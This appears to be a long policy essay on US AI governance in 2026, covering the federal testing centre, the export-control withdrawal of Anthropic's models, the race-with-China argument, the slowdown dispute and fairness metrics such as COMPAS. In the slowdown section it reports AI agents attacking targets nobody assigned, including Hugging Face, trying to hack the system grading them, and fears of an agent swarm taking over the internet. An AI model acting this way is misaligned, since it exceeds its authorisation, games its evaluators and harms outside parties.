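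CAISI was already doing some of this work. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated its existing partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the centre versions with weakened safeguards or none. This lets testers measure what a model can do if someone gets past its refusals, which matters more for national security than how it refuses.

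Four weeks later Trump signed the order on advanced AI. As published in the Federal Register, it lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered and gives NIST only a consulting role. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, called this the wrong design because CAISI already had relationships with developers and belonged to an agency that publishes its standards. She argued that the NSA should supply classified threat information while CAISI ran a public standard. She also cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order.

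Critics objected to the order for opposite reasons. Before Trump signed it, Loesel (2026), an analyst at the free-market James Madison Institute, complained that the administration was rebuilding something very like Biden's reporting requirement, and arguably more intrusive. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought that the order provided the framework for a workable system but that Trump was wrong to leave it voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three ways a voluntary system could miss a dangerous model: its developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the problem. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, according to Tillipman.

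### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version available to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The models returned on 1 July.

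Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported that the decision was apparently triggered by Amazon's report of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because officials had relied on no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's Pentagon contract, so outsiders could not easily tell whether officials were worried about the model or punishing its developer.

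On 26 June OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events as evidence for the claim in its title. It argues that although no single step amounts to a licence, the government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it first and decides when the public can have it, and that every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

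Adam Conner, who wrote that article for the liberal think tank, made the same argument in the legal publication Lawfare in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and listed what outsiders still didn't know about it, including which models it covers and whether a participating company may share a model with a foreign government. Because Conner wrote both articles, they don't independently confirm each other.

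The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and a legal analysis in Just Security said that Trump could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But the Commerce Department got Anthropic's models withdrawn without a new law, because it already had power over exports. Government purchasing could also be used to pressure developers. Tillipman pointed out that the big developers all sell to federal agencies or want to, and that a contracting officer can favour a company that took part in the voluntary framework without a formal licensing requirement.

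"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what happened in June and early July 2026, when one company lost its products and another waited for approval. It is less clear that the phrase describes a lasting system, since those are two cases within a month. The phrase is also too generous in one respect, because a real licensing law would normally give applicants published criteria and a way to appeal. Conner accepted that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to a president doing it in secret and alone.

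Officials finished the framework in August but have not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it.

Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, blamed the improvisation on the Trump administration's earlier dismissal of the risks. He told Politico, in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted, that the administration had done no preparatory work, had hired no experts, and now approved models by a "vibes-based system". This is too harsh on CAISI, which had carried out dozens of evaluations by then. The criticism is fairer when applied to the officials who decided on 12 June, if Transformer was right that they acted without a formal test.

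### Money, staff and independence

CAISI has never had much money for this work. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion and told it to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Of this, "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. That maximum is about 0.5 percent of NIST's budget. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. In April a group of House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2027, citing the need to keep America's "edge" (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026).

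CAISI's existence also depends on the Commerce Secretary, who could rename or close it. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Tillipman, too, thought that Congress should fix CAISI's lack of money and legal footing, and that these weaknesses did not justify giving its role to the NSA.

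By the end of October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, which is far from the "demonstrable risks" the Commerce Department had talked about the year before. The Associated Press investigated the centre in November, and the headlines of two versions of its story still call it the US center for AI safety. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a "tiny" division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports, citing sources, that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

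The centre's partners are still producing public work. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) meant to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). NIST also opened a separate platform in July that grades models on data it keeps private (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Developers can't train a model on test questions they have never seen, so the grades should be harder to inflate.

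### Which harms lost attention

The argument that only the label changed is strong for weapons and cyberattacks. Government testers have access to more companies' models than in 2024, and the order of June 2026 assigned several more agencies to the problem. The argument is weak for discrimination and synthetic content, which officials removed from the research agreement and left out of the centre's duties. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework, as Brookings pointed out.

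The narrower list has a reasonable defence. A centre with at most $10 million should do what nobody else can, and only the government can test a model against classified knowledge of nerve agents or foreign hacking. A university needs only an ordinary account and some invented CVs to test whether a chatbot ranks job applicants differently by race, and courts and civil rights agencies can act on the findings.

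OMB tells every agency to mitigate unlawful discrimination in its high-impact AI but leaves the agencies to work out how to measure it. They would normally look to NIST for a method. If NIST does less on the subject, a housing agency and a veterans' hospital may each invent their own test or accept the vendor's.

It is less clear whether the centre's remit covers loss of human control over a model. Biden's order named this risk, but the Congressional Research Service sees Trump's June order as part of a move away from "AI safety", in the sense of aligning AI with human values, and towards protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The Commerce Department introduces its list of risks with "such as", so the list doesn't exclude tests of whether a model evades its operators, and a centre named after superintelligence might be expected to run them. Outsiders can't check whether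 it does, because the centre has stopped publishing its research.

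## "Competitiveness" and the argument that safety must give way to it

American officials have said since 2019 that the United States must lead the world in AI. They have meant at least five different things by this, and a safety rule that hinders one kind of leadership can help another.

### What the United States is said to compete for

The most familiar goal is to have the best models, as measured by tests of what they can do. Officials also want companies, public agencies and ordinary people to adopt AI widely. They want military advantage and more exports of American chips, cloud services and models. They also want control of international standards, because a company whose own methods become the norm doesn't have to change its products.

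These goals can conflict. The Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of federal policy, describes approvals for G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The department presents the sales as promoting "continued American AI dominance". The sales help exports, but while chips are scarce, they leave fewer for American developers to train models on. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download involves a similar trade-off, since it attracts foreign users but also gives the technology to foreign rivals.

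Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adoption has mattered most in the past. On Ding's account, the United States rose in the late nineteenth century because it spread new manufacturing methods through its whole economy, even though Germany led in advanced industries such as chemicals. If AI works the same way, a country with the second-best models could gain more from AI than the country with the best ones.

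The table shows which goals appear in five statements of American policy.

| Document | Best models | Adoption | Exports | Standards | Military advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859, February 2019 | Yes: research breakthroughs | Yes | Yes: opening foreign markets | Yes | Partly: keeping technology from adversaries |
| Biden's national security memorandum, October 2024 | Yes | Yes, within national security agencies | Hardly | Yes: international norms | Yes |
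| Order 14179, January 2025 | Implied by "dominance" | Not named | Not named | Not named | Only as "national security" |
| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Yes | Partly: productivity at work | Yes | Partly: against strict foreign rules | Partly: rivals' military use of AI |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In his 2019 order, Trump told agencies to open foreign markets to American AI companies while keeping critical technology away from "strategic competitors". He also counted public trust, civil liberties and privacy among the principles of American leadership in AI. He asked agencies to reduce barriers to the safe testing and use of AI, and did not present safety as an obstacle.

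Biden kept the goal of leadership. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted the sale of those chips to China. In the October 2024 memorandum, Biden warned that a government that adopted AI too slowly risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He ordered officials to attract foreign AI researchers and protect developers from espionage, and he told the AI Safety Institute to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release. So both parties have framed AI policy as a competition, and Biden's officials treated safety testing as part of competing.

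Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under Biden's AI order that conflicted with the new policy. He did not define dominance or name China. He called Biden's policies barriers to innovation, but did not identify any product they had delayed.

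Vice President JD Vance gave the fuller argument at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He wanted American AI to be the "gold standard worldwide" and the United States to be other countries' preferred partner. He criticised European rules and warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry. Vance conceded that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but said that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether it would benefit the public or the company. His allies repeated that suspicion nineteen months later.

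The Action Plan followed in July, with more than ninety recommended actions. The Department of Commerce summarises its three pillars as faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The White House argued that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" sets the world's standards and gains the economic and military benefits. The plan therefore recommends fewer regulations, quicker permits for data centres and power plants, support for open-weight models, and exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. It also recommends tighter enforcement of chip controls, tests for national security risks, and research into why models behave as they do, which it acknowledges developers poorly understand. The plan is more favourable to safety research than Vance's speech, and places most of it under innovation or security.

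### The race argument

The case for putting competitiveness ahead of safety has five premises, though politicians rarely state them all:

1. The contest has a winner, who will keep a large advantage.
2. The American lead over China is small.
3. Safety measures slow American developers by enough to matter.
4. China would not slow down too.
5. Losing to China would be worse than the risks of racing.

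The argument holds only if all of these premises are true. If the United States had a large lead, for example, it could give up part of that lead to be more cautious.

### Whether the contest has a winner

The best evidence that the AI race could have a winner is that AI increasingly helps to develop AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If better models speed up research, a company six months ahead has better tools for developing the next models, and its lead could grow until nobody can catch up.

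Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, doubts that anyone has shown this. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks which capabilities the leader must be ahead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He thinks the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and engineering talent.

Past races support the doubt that winning brings a lasting advantage. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for only four years and gained no lasting control over the Soviet Union from it. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which the United States won by landing on the Moon in 1969, but the Soviet Union remained a major space power afterwards. Self-improving AI could be different, because bombs and rockets cannot design better versions of themselves. That possibility makes the premise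 plausible for frontier models, and more so than a year ago. It is hard to see how the premise applies to adoption or exports, which have no point at which one country has won.

### How large the American lead is

The gap looks small if one compares finished models. Stanford's AI Index reported that in a popular ranking where people choose between two anonymous answers, the best American model outscored the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one scale, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

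If progress has sped up as Amodei describes, however, a seven-month lag is a larger gap in capability now than it would have been in 2024.

The gap in computing power is much wider, and American chip controls are part of the reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year and 2 percent by 2027. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

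The controls have not stopped China from building strong models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first version of the rules. Smuggling also helps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, a range too wide to rely on. Chinese companies can also learn from American models by training on their answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

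Distillation complicates the case for speed. If Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of the best American ones, each American advance also helps them improve, and faster American development widens the gap by less than it seems to.

Trump's own decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that the American lead is narrow. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, far more powerful than anything the rules had previously allowed, to approved customers in China in return for a 25 percent government share of the sales. His advisers argued that this would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The decision put exports ahead of the lead in models, whereas a government that thought a few months' delay would be disastrous might be expected to block the sales.

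### How much time safety measures cost

The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the delay to GPT-5.6 show how a government's safety concerns can hold up a product. Anthropic's models were unavailable for nineteen days, about 9 percent of a seven-month lead. A few interventions of that length each year would add up to a meaningful share of such a lead.

Those weeks are a poor measure of how much safety work normally sets a company back, because officials were improvising under export law and a company can usually run tests while it is still finishing a model. The suspension also stopped sales but did not obviously stop Anthropic from working on its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. This is evidence that caution can hurt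 a company commercially, though Amodei benefits from being thought cautious.

Three months after the suspension, Anthropic was nevertheless winning the AI race, according to Dave Karpf, a critic of the company. He wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that it had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was beating OpenAI "at its own game".

How much a safety measure reduces competitiveness depends heavily on which sense of "safety" is meant. Holding back a frontier model for six months would slow its developer, but requiring a bank to check its lending software for discrimination takes up the bank's time and has almost no effect on the next model from OpenAI or Google. At most, then, the race argument applies to measures that delay research or release at the frontier, and it does not support the politicians who use it against AI regulation in general.

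### Whether China would slow down

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb China's AI, The Straits Times reported in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

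But Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad. The researchers quoted in Global Times objected mostly to that combination. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. We can't infer much from a refusal on those terms about how China would answer an offer without the chip controls.

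There are also signs that Beijing might negotiate. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Chinese developers already face a form of advance approval that American ones don't. Since August 2023, China has required many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with regulators. Much of that review concerns political content, so it is weak evidence of worry about dangerous capabilities, but it shows that Beijing will accept some delay to AI products for the sake of control.

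The AI race between the US and China can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a joint slowdown. But if both governments thought the race dangerous enough, each would prefer slowing down together even to winning alone. The race would then be an assurance game, in which each side will slow down if it is confident that the other will. Promises to slow down achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma unless somebody can enforce them, but good inspection may be enough in an assurance game. Whether China would slow down therefore depends partly on how dangerous Beijing thinks AI is, and partly on whether each country can check what happens in the other's data centres.

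### Whether losing is worse than racing

Even if China would not slow down, it doesn't follow that the United States should race. A unilateral slowdown is worthwhile when

(reduction in the chance of catastrophe) × (cost of catastrophe) > (increase in the chance of losing) × (cost of losing).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing AI development cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent and raises the chance that China overtakes the United States from 20 to 30 percent. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as being overtaken. If the American lead is large enough that slowing down raises China's chance by only one percentage point, it is worthwhile as long as the catastrophe would be more than half as bad as being overtaken. People who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about slowing down because they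 disagree about the size of the lead.

Those who think losing would be very bad point to what an authoritarian government could do with the strongest AI, including mass surveillance, cyberattacks and coercion of its neighbours. Amodei shares this fear. The best reply is that an AI beyond its developers' control would also harm the country that built it. Bauschard asks why anybody assumes the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

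*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this trade-off. Each team chooses how much care to take. Care reduces the chance of disaster but also makes the team less likely to finish first. Teams take less care the more they dislike the idea of a rival succeeding. Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams and, less obviously, when teams know how far along the others are. The model assumes that the first team to finish wins, so it isn't evidence that the AI contest has a winner. It does suggest that language that makes losing sound intolerable can add to the danger.

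### The slowdown dispute of 2026

All five premises came up in public in the second half of 2026. On 28 July, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

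The employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Their main concern was automated AI research. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no company or country can slow progress alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the same reasoning to competing companies and reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had discussed the "need" to slow down.

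Amodei went further on 12 September. He argued for slowing down immediately because AI was playing a growing part in its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet.

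Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

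Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

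Trump also called the executives' fears a "hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world. This changes his argument, because if AI carries no serious risk, a slowdown has no benefit and he doesn't need to mention China to oppose one. The race argument matters only to someone who thinks that the danger is real and that racing is still the better choice. Trump has not said how much danger he would accept to stay ahead.

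David Sacks, an investor who has shaped much of Trump's AI policy, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. On this view, Anthropic would like rules that it can afford to follow but newer competitors can't. Sacks said that companies worried about their unreleased models could hold them back, and should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission. He added that their motives weren't purely altruistic, because they could face huge liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

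The suspicion is reasonable. Karpf thinks unregulated competition is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but also distrusts a plan to slow the race when it comes from the company that is winning. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, so it stands to gain commercially from policies that hold China back.

But several facts count against the charge. Executives at rival companies supported the proposal, although a freeze would leave some of them behind. Amodei opposes letting companies use compliance with a new law as a defense against lawsuits, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite. Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that harsh would hardly protect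 an incumbent, so Trump's complaint and Sacks's can't both be right.

A company can slow down on its own, as Sacks says, but antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to do so. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's help.

### The voluntary accord and the November proposals

On 29 September Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Vance praised the administration for preferring to work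 with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November with an outline for a bill. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI with little human involvement), and a broader mechanism for pacing frontier AI development. Terry (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats were about to take control of Congress, and Stanton (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye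 oversight*, 2026) thought they could push a bill through. Trump could still veto it. Londono (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, saw the veto threat as a chance for light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

By then both sides had conceded a lot. Trump's accord accepts that companies need outside checks, and it mentions possible future "laws or regulations". His administration had already used export law to get a model withdrawn. Sacks supports companies that hold back dangerous models and accepts that they may be liable for the damage their products do.

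Amodei accepts parts of the race argument. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His support for pacing depends on China not catching up, so he wants the United States to maintain its export controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip export bills that Amodei supports: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. Amodei also admits that a leading company accelerates the whole field, even if it uses its position to promote safety.

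Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is about seven months, a one-year slowdown by American companies alone would more than erase it. He says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the lead, which can be true only if China slows down too or if chip controls make the lead considerably longer. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That may be true for a delay of two or three months, but nobody in the dispute has given good evidence that it is true for two years.

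Amodei wants both cooperation with China and containment of it, as Chinese critics say. These aims are not necessarily inconsistent. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and the two superpowers still agreed to limit nuclear missiles in 1972. But the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American arsenal by then, whereas Amodei is asking China to accept limits while it is behind and American policy is meant to keep it behind.

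The executives have also given up little so far by supporting a slowdown. Basu reports that on the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

### The claim that safety helps the United States compete

The opposing view is that safety and competitiveness usually go together. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has dismissed AI risks as overblown, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned." His statement is not evidence for this view, but there are better arguments for it.

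In 2022 OpenAI researchers published results from InstructGPT, a model trained on people's ratings of its answers, using methods that had come partly out of safety research. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The technique was meant to make models do what people intend, and it also made a much better product. Every major chatbot developer has since used some form of it. This is strong evidence that some safety research is commercially worthwhile. That evidence doesn't extend to measures such as refusing questions about pathogens, which makes a model less useful to legitimate biologists.

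The Action Plan, written by Trump's advisers, supports the argument about adoption. It says that slow adoption, more than any lack of good models, is holding back the benefits of AI. Among the causes in fields such as health care, it lists distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk management. A hospital that doesn't know how to judge a diagnostic tool may reasonably decline to buy it, but a trusted test could persuade the hospital otherwise. The plan also blames complicated regulation, so it supports clear standards more than it supports additional rules.

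An accident can slow a technology's adoption for much longer than testing does. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators did not approve construction of another new nuclear plant until 2012. The accident was only one cause, because orders had already been falling as costs rose and demand for electricity weakened. The industry blames some of those costs on safety regulation. This history offers lessons about both disasters and badly designed rules, and each side of the AI debate tends to cite only the lesson that supports its position.

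AI investors don't seem to have reacted as they would if the argument were right. OpenAI delayed selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that safety failures have a commercial cost. Yet Basu also reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, months after its agents began hacking outside systems. Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

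Amodei says caution helps with hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but points out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice whether or not it influenced them. Other companies could then overestimate how much the practice matters.

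The case that safety supports competitiveness is strongest for security. If a Chinese intelligence service steals a model's weights, the developer immediately loses its lead in that model, however fast it was moving. Safety measures in the frontier or national security sense include protecting weights from theft, catching fraudulent accounts before they can copy a model's answers, and checking that agents stay inside their test environments. The first two directly protect the American lead. Officials in both parties already accept this, which is probably why security has remained part of federal AI policy through every change in its vocabulary.

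## Fairness, and the dispute over whether correcting for discrimination distorts the truth

Fairness, unlike security, has not kept its place in federal AI policy. Biden's officials treated a much worse outcome for one group as a sign that an AI system might be faulty. Trump's officials argue that removing the difference can itself make the system faulty, because its answers may then no longer follow the evidence. Much of this dispute is an old argument about civil rights law, but some of it is mathematical, because fairness has several exact definitions and a system usually can't satisfy all of them.

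### Definitions that conflict

Suppose an employer uses software to decide which job applicants get an interview, and an applicant counts as "qualified" if he or she could do the job well. Researchers commonly use three measures of whether such a filter is fair:

- **Equal selection rates:** the filter passes the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** the filter wrongly rejects the same share of qualified applicants in each group, and wrongly passes the same share of unqualified ones.
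- **Calibration:** a score means the same thing in each group. If the software gives some applicants a 70 percent chance of being qualified, about 70 percent of them are, whichever group they belong to. For a filter that only passes or rejects people, the nearest equivalent is that the same share of those it passes are qualified.

Measures of fairness can conflict when the groups have different base rates, or shares of qualified people. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, and 40 of 100 in group B. The filter passes 60 people from A, of whom 48 are qualified, and 40 from B, of whom 32 are. In both groups, 80 percent of the people it passes are qualified, and it finds 80 percent of the qualified applicants. But an unqualified applicant from A is more than twice as likely to get an interview as one from B, because the filter passes 12 of the 40 unqualified applicants in A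 (30 percent) and only 8 of the 60 in B (13 percent).

Better programming can't remove that gap while the other figures stay equal. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using a formula that holds for any filter of this kind:

share of unqualified people passed = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*

Here *p* is the group's base rate, *v* is the share of passed applicants who are qualified, and *t* is the share of qualified applicants whom the filter passes. If *v* and *t* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the left side must differ too. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Calibration and a version of equal error rates can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Both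 can hold approximately only if one of those two conditions approximately holds.

Both papers grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 24 percent of white defendants. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica and Northpointe were each right by their own measure, but COMPAS could not have passed both tests because the recorded reoffending rate was higher among Black defendants.

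### A hiring filter and its records

Those calculations assume that somebody knows who is qualified. A real employer has only records, such as test results, degrees and past ratings.

A filter that follows the records exactly passes the 60 applicants from group A and the 40 from group B who are recorded as qualified. It makes no errors when judged against the records, yet B's selection rate is two-thirds of A's. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of disparate impact, which means that a rule that is neutral on its face produces a much worse outcome for one group, regardless of intent.

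The employer could equalise the rates by passing 50 from each group. It would then reject ten people recorded as qualified and pass ten recorded as unqualified. Whether that makes the filter worse depends on whether the records are right. The table counts wrong decisions among the 200 applicants, assuming the employer picks the right individuals within each group.

| Who is really qualified | Pass 60 from A, 40 from B | Pass 50 from each | Pass 60 from A, 50 from B |
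|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in A and 40 in B: the records are accurate | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 in A and 50 in B: the records miss ten people in B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 in A and 50 in B: the records also flatter ten people in A | 20 | 0 | 10 |

If the records are accurate, equalising replaces correct decisions with mistakes. If they understate group B and overstate group A, equalising removes every mistake. If they understate only B, it is best to pass ten more people from B and keep the decisions for A unchanged, which also raises the ratio to 0.83.

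It is optimistic to assume that the employer would pick the right individuals. If only ten of B's 60 rejected applicants were qualified and the employer chose ten of the 60 at random, it would pick fewer than two qualified applicants on average. A target for the totals doesn't identify the applicants who were misjudged, so an employer who suspects the records are wrong usually does better to fix them.

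Lenders have done this. NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair lending, described an example in a comment to the federal consumer finance regulator, citing guidance that ten federal agencies issued in 1994. Lenders who looked only at gross income were underrating elderly applicants, who receive more untaxed income, because a dollar of untaxed income is worth more than a taxed one. Lenders corrected for this by "grossing up" the untaxed income before comparing applicants. This gave them a more accurate picture, and more elderly people got credit.

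In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found much larger errors in software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much a patient would cost and used that to estimate how ill the patient was. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

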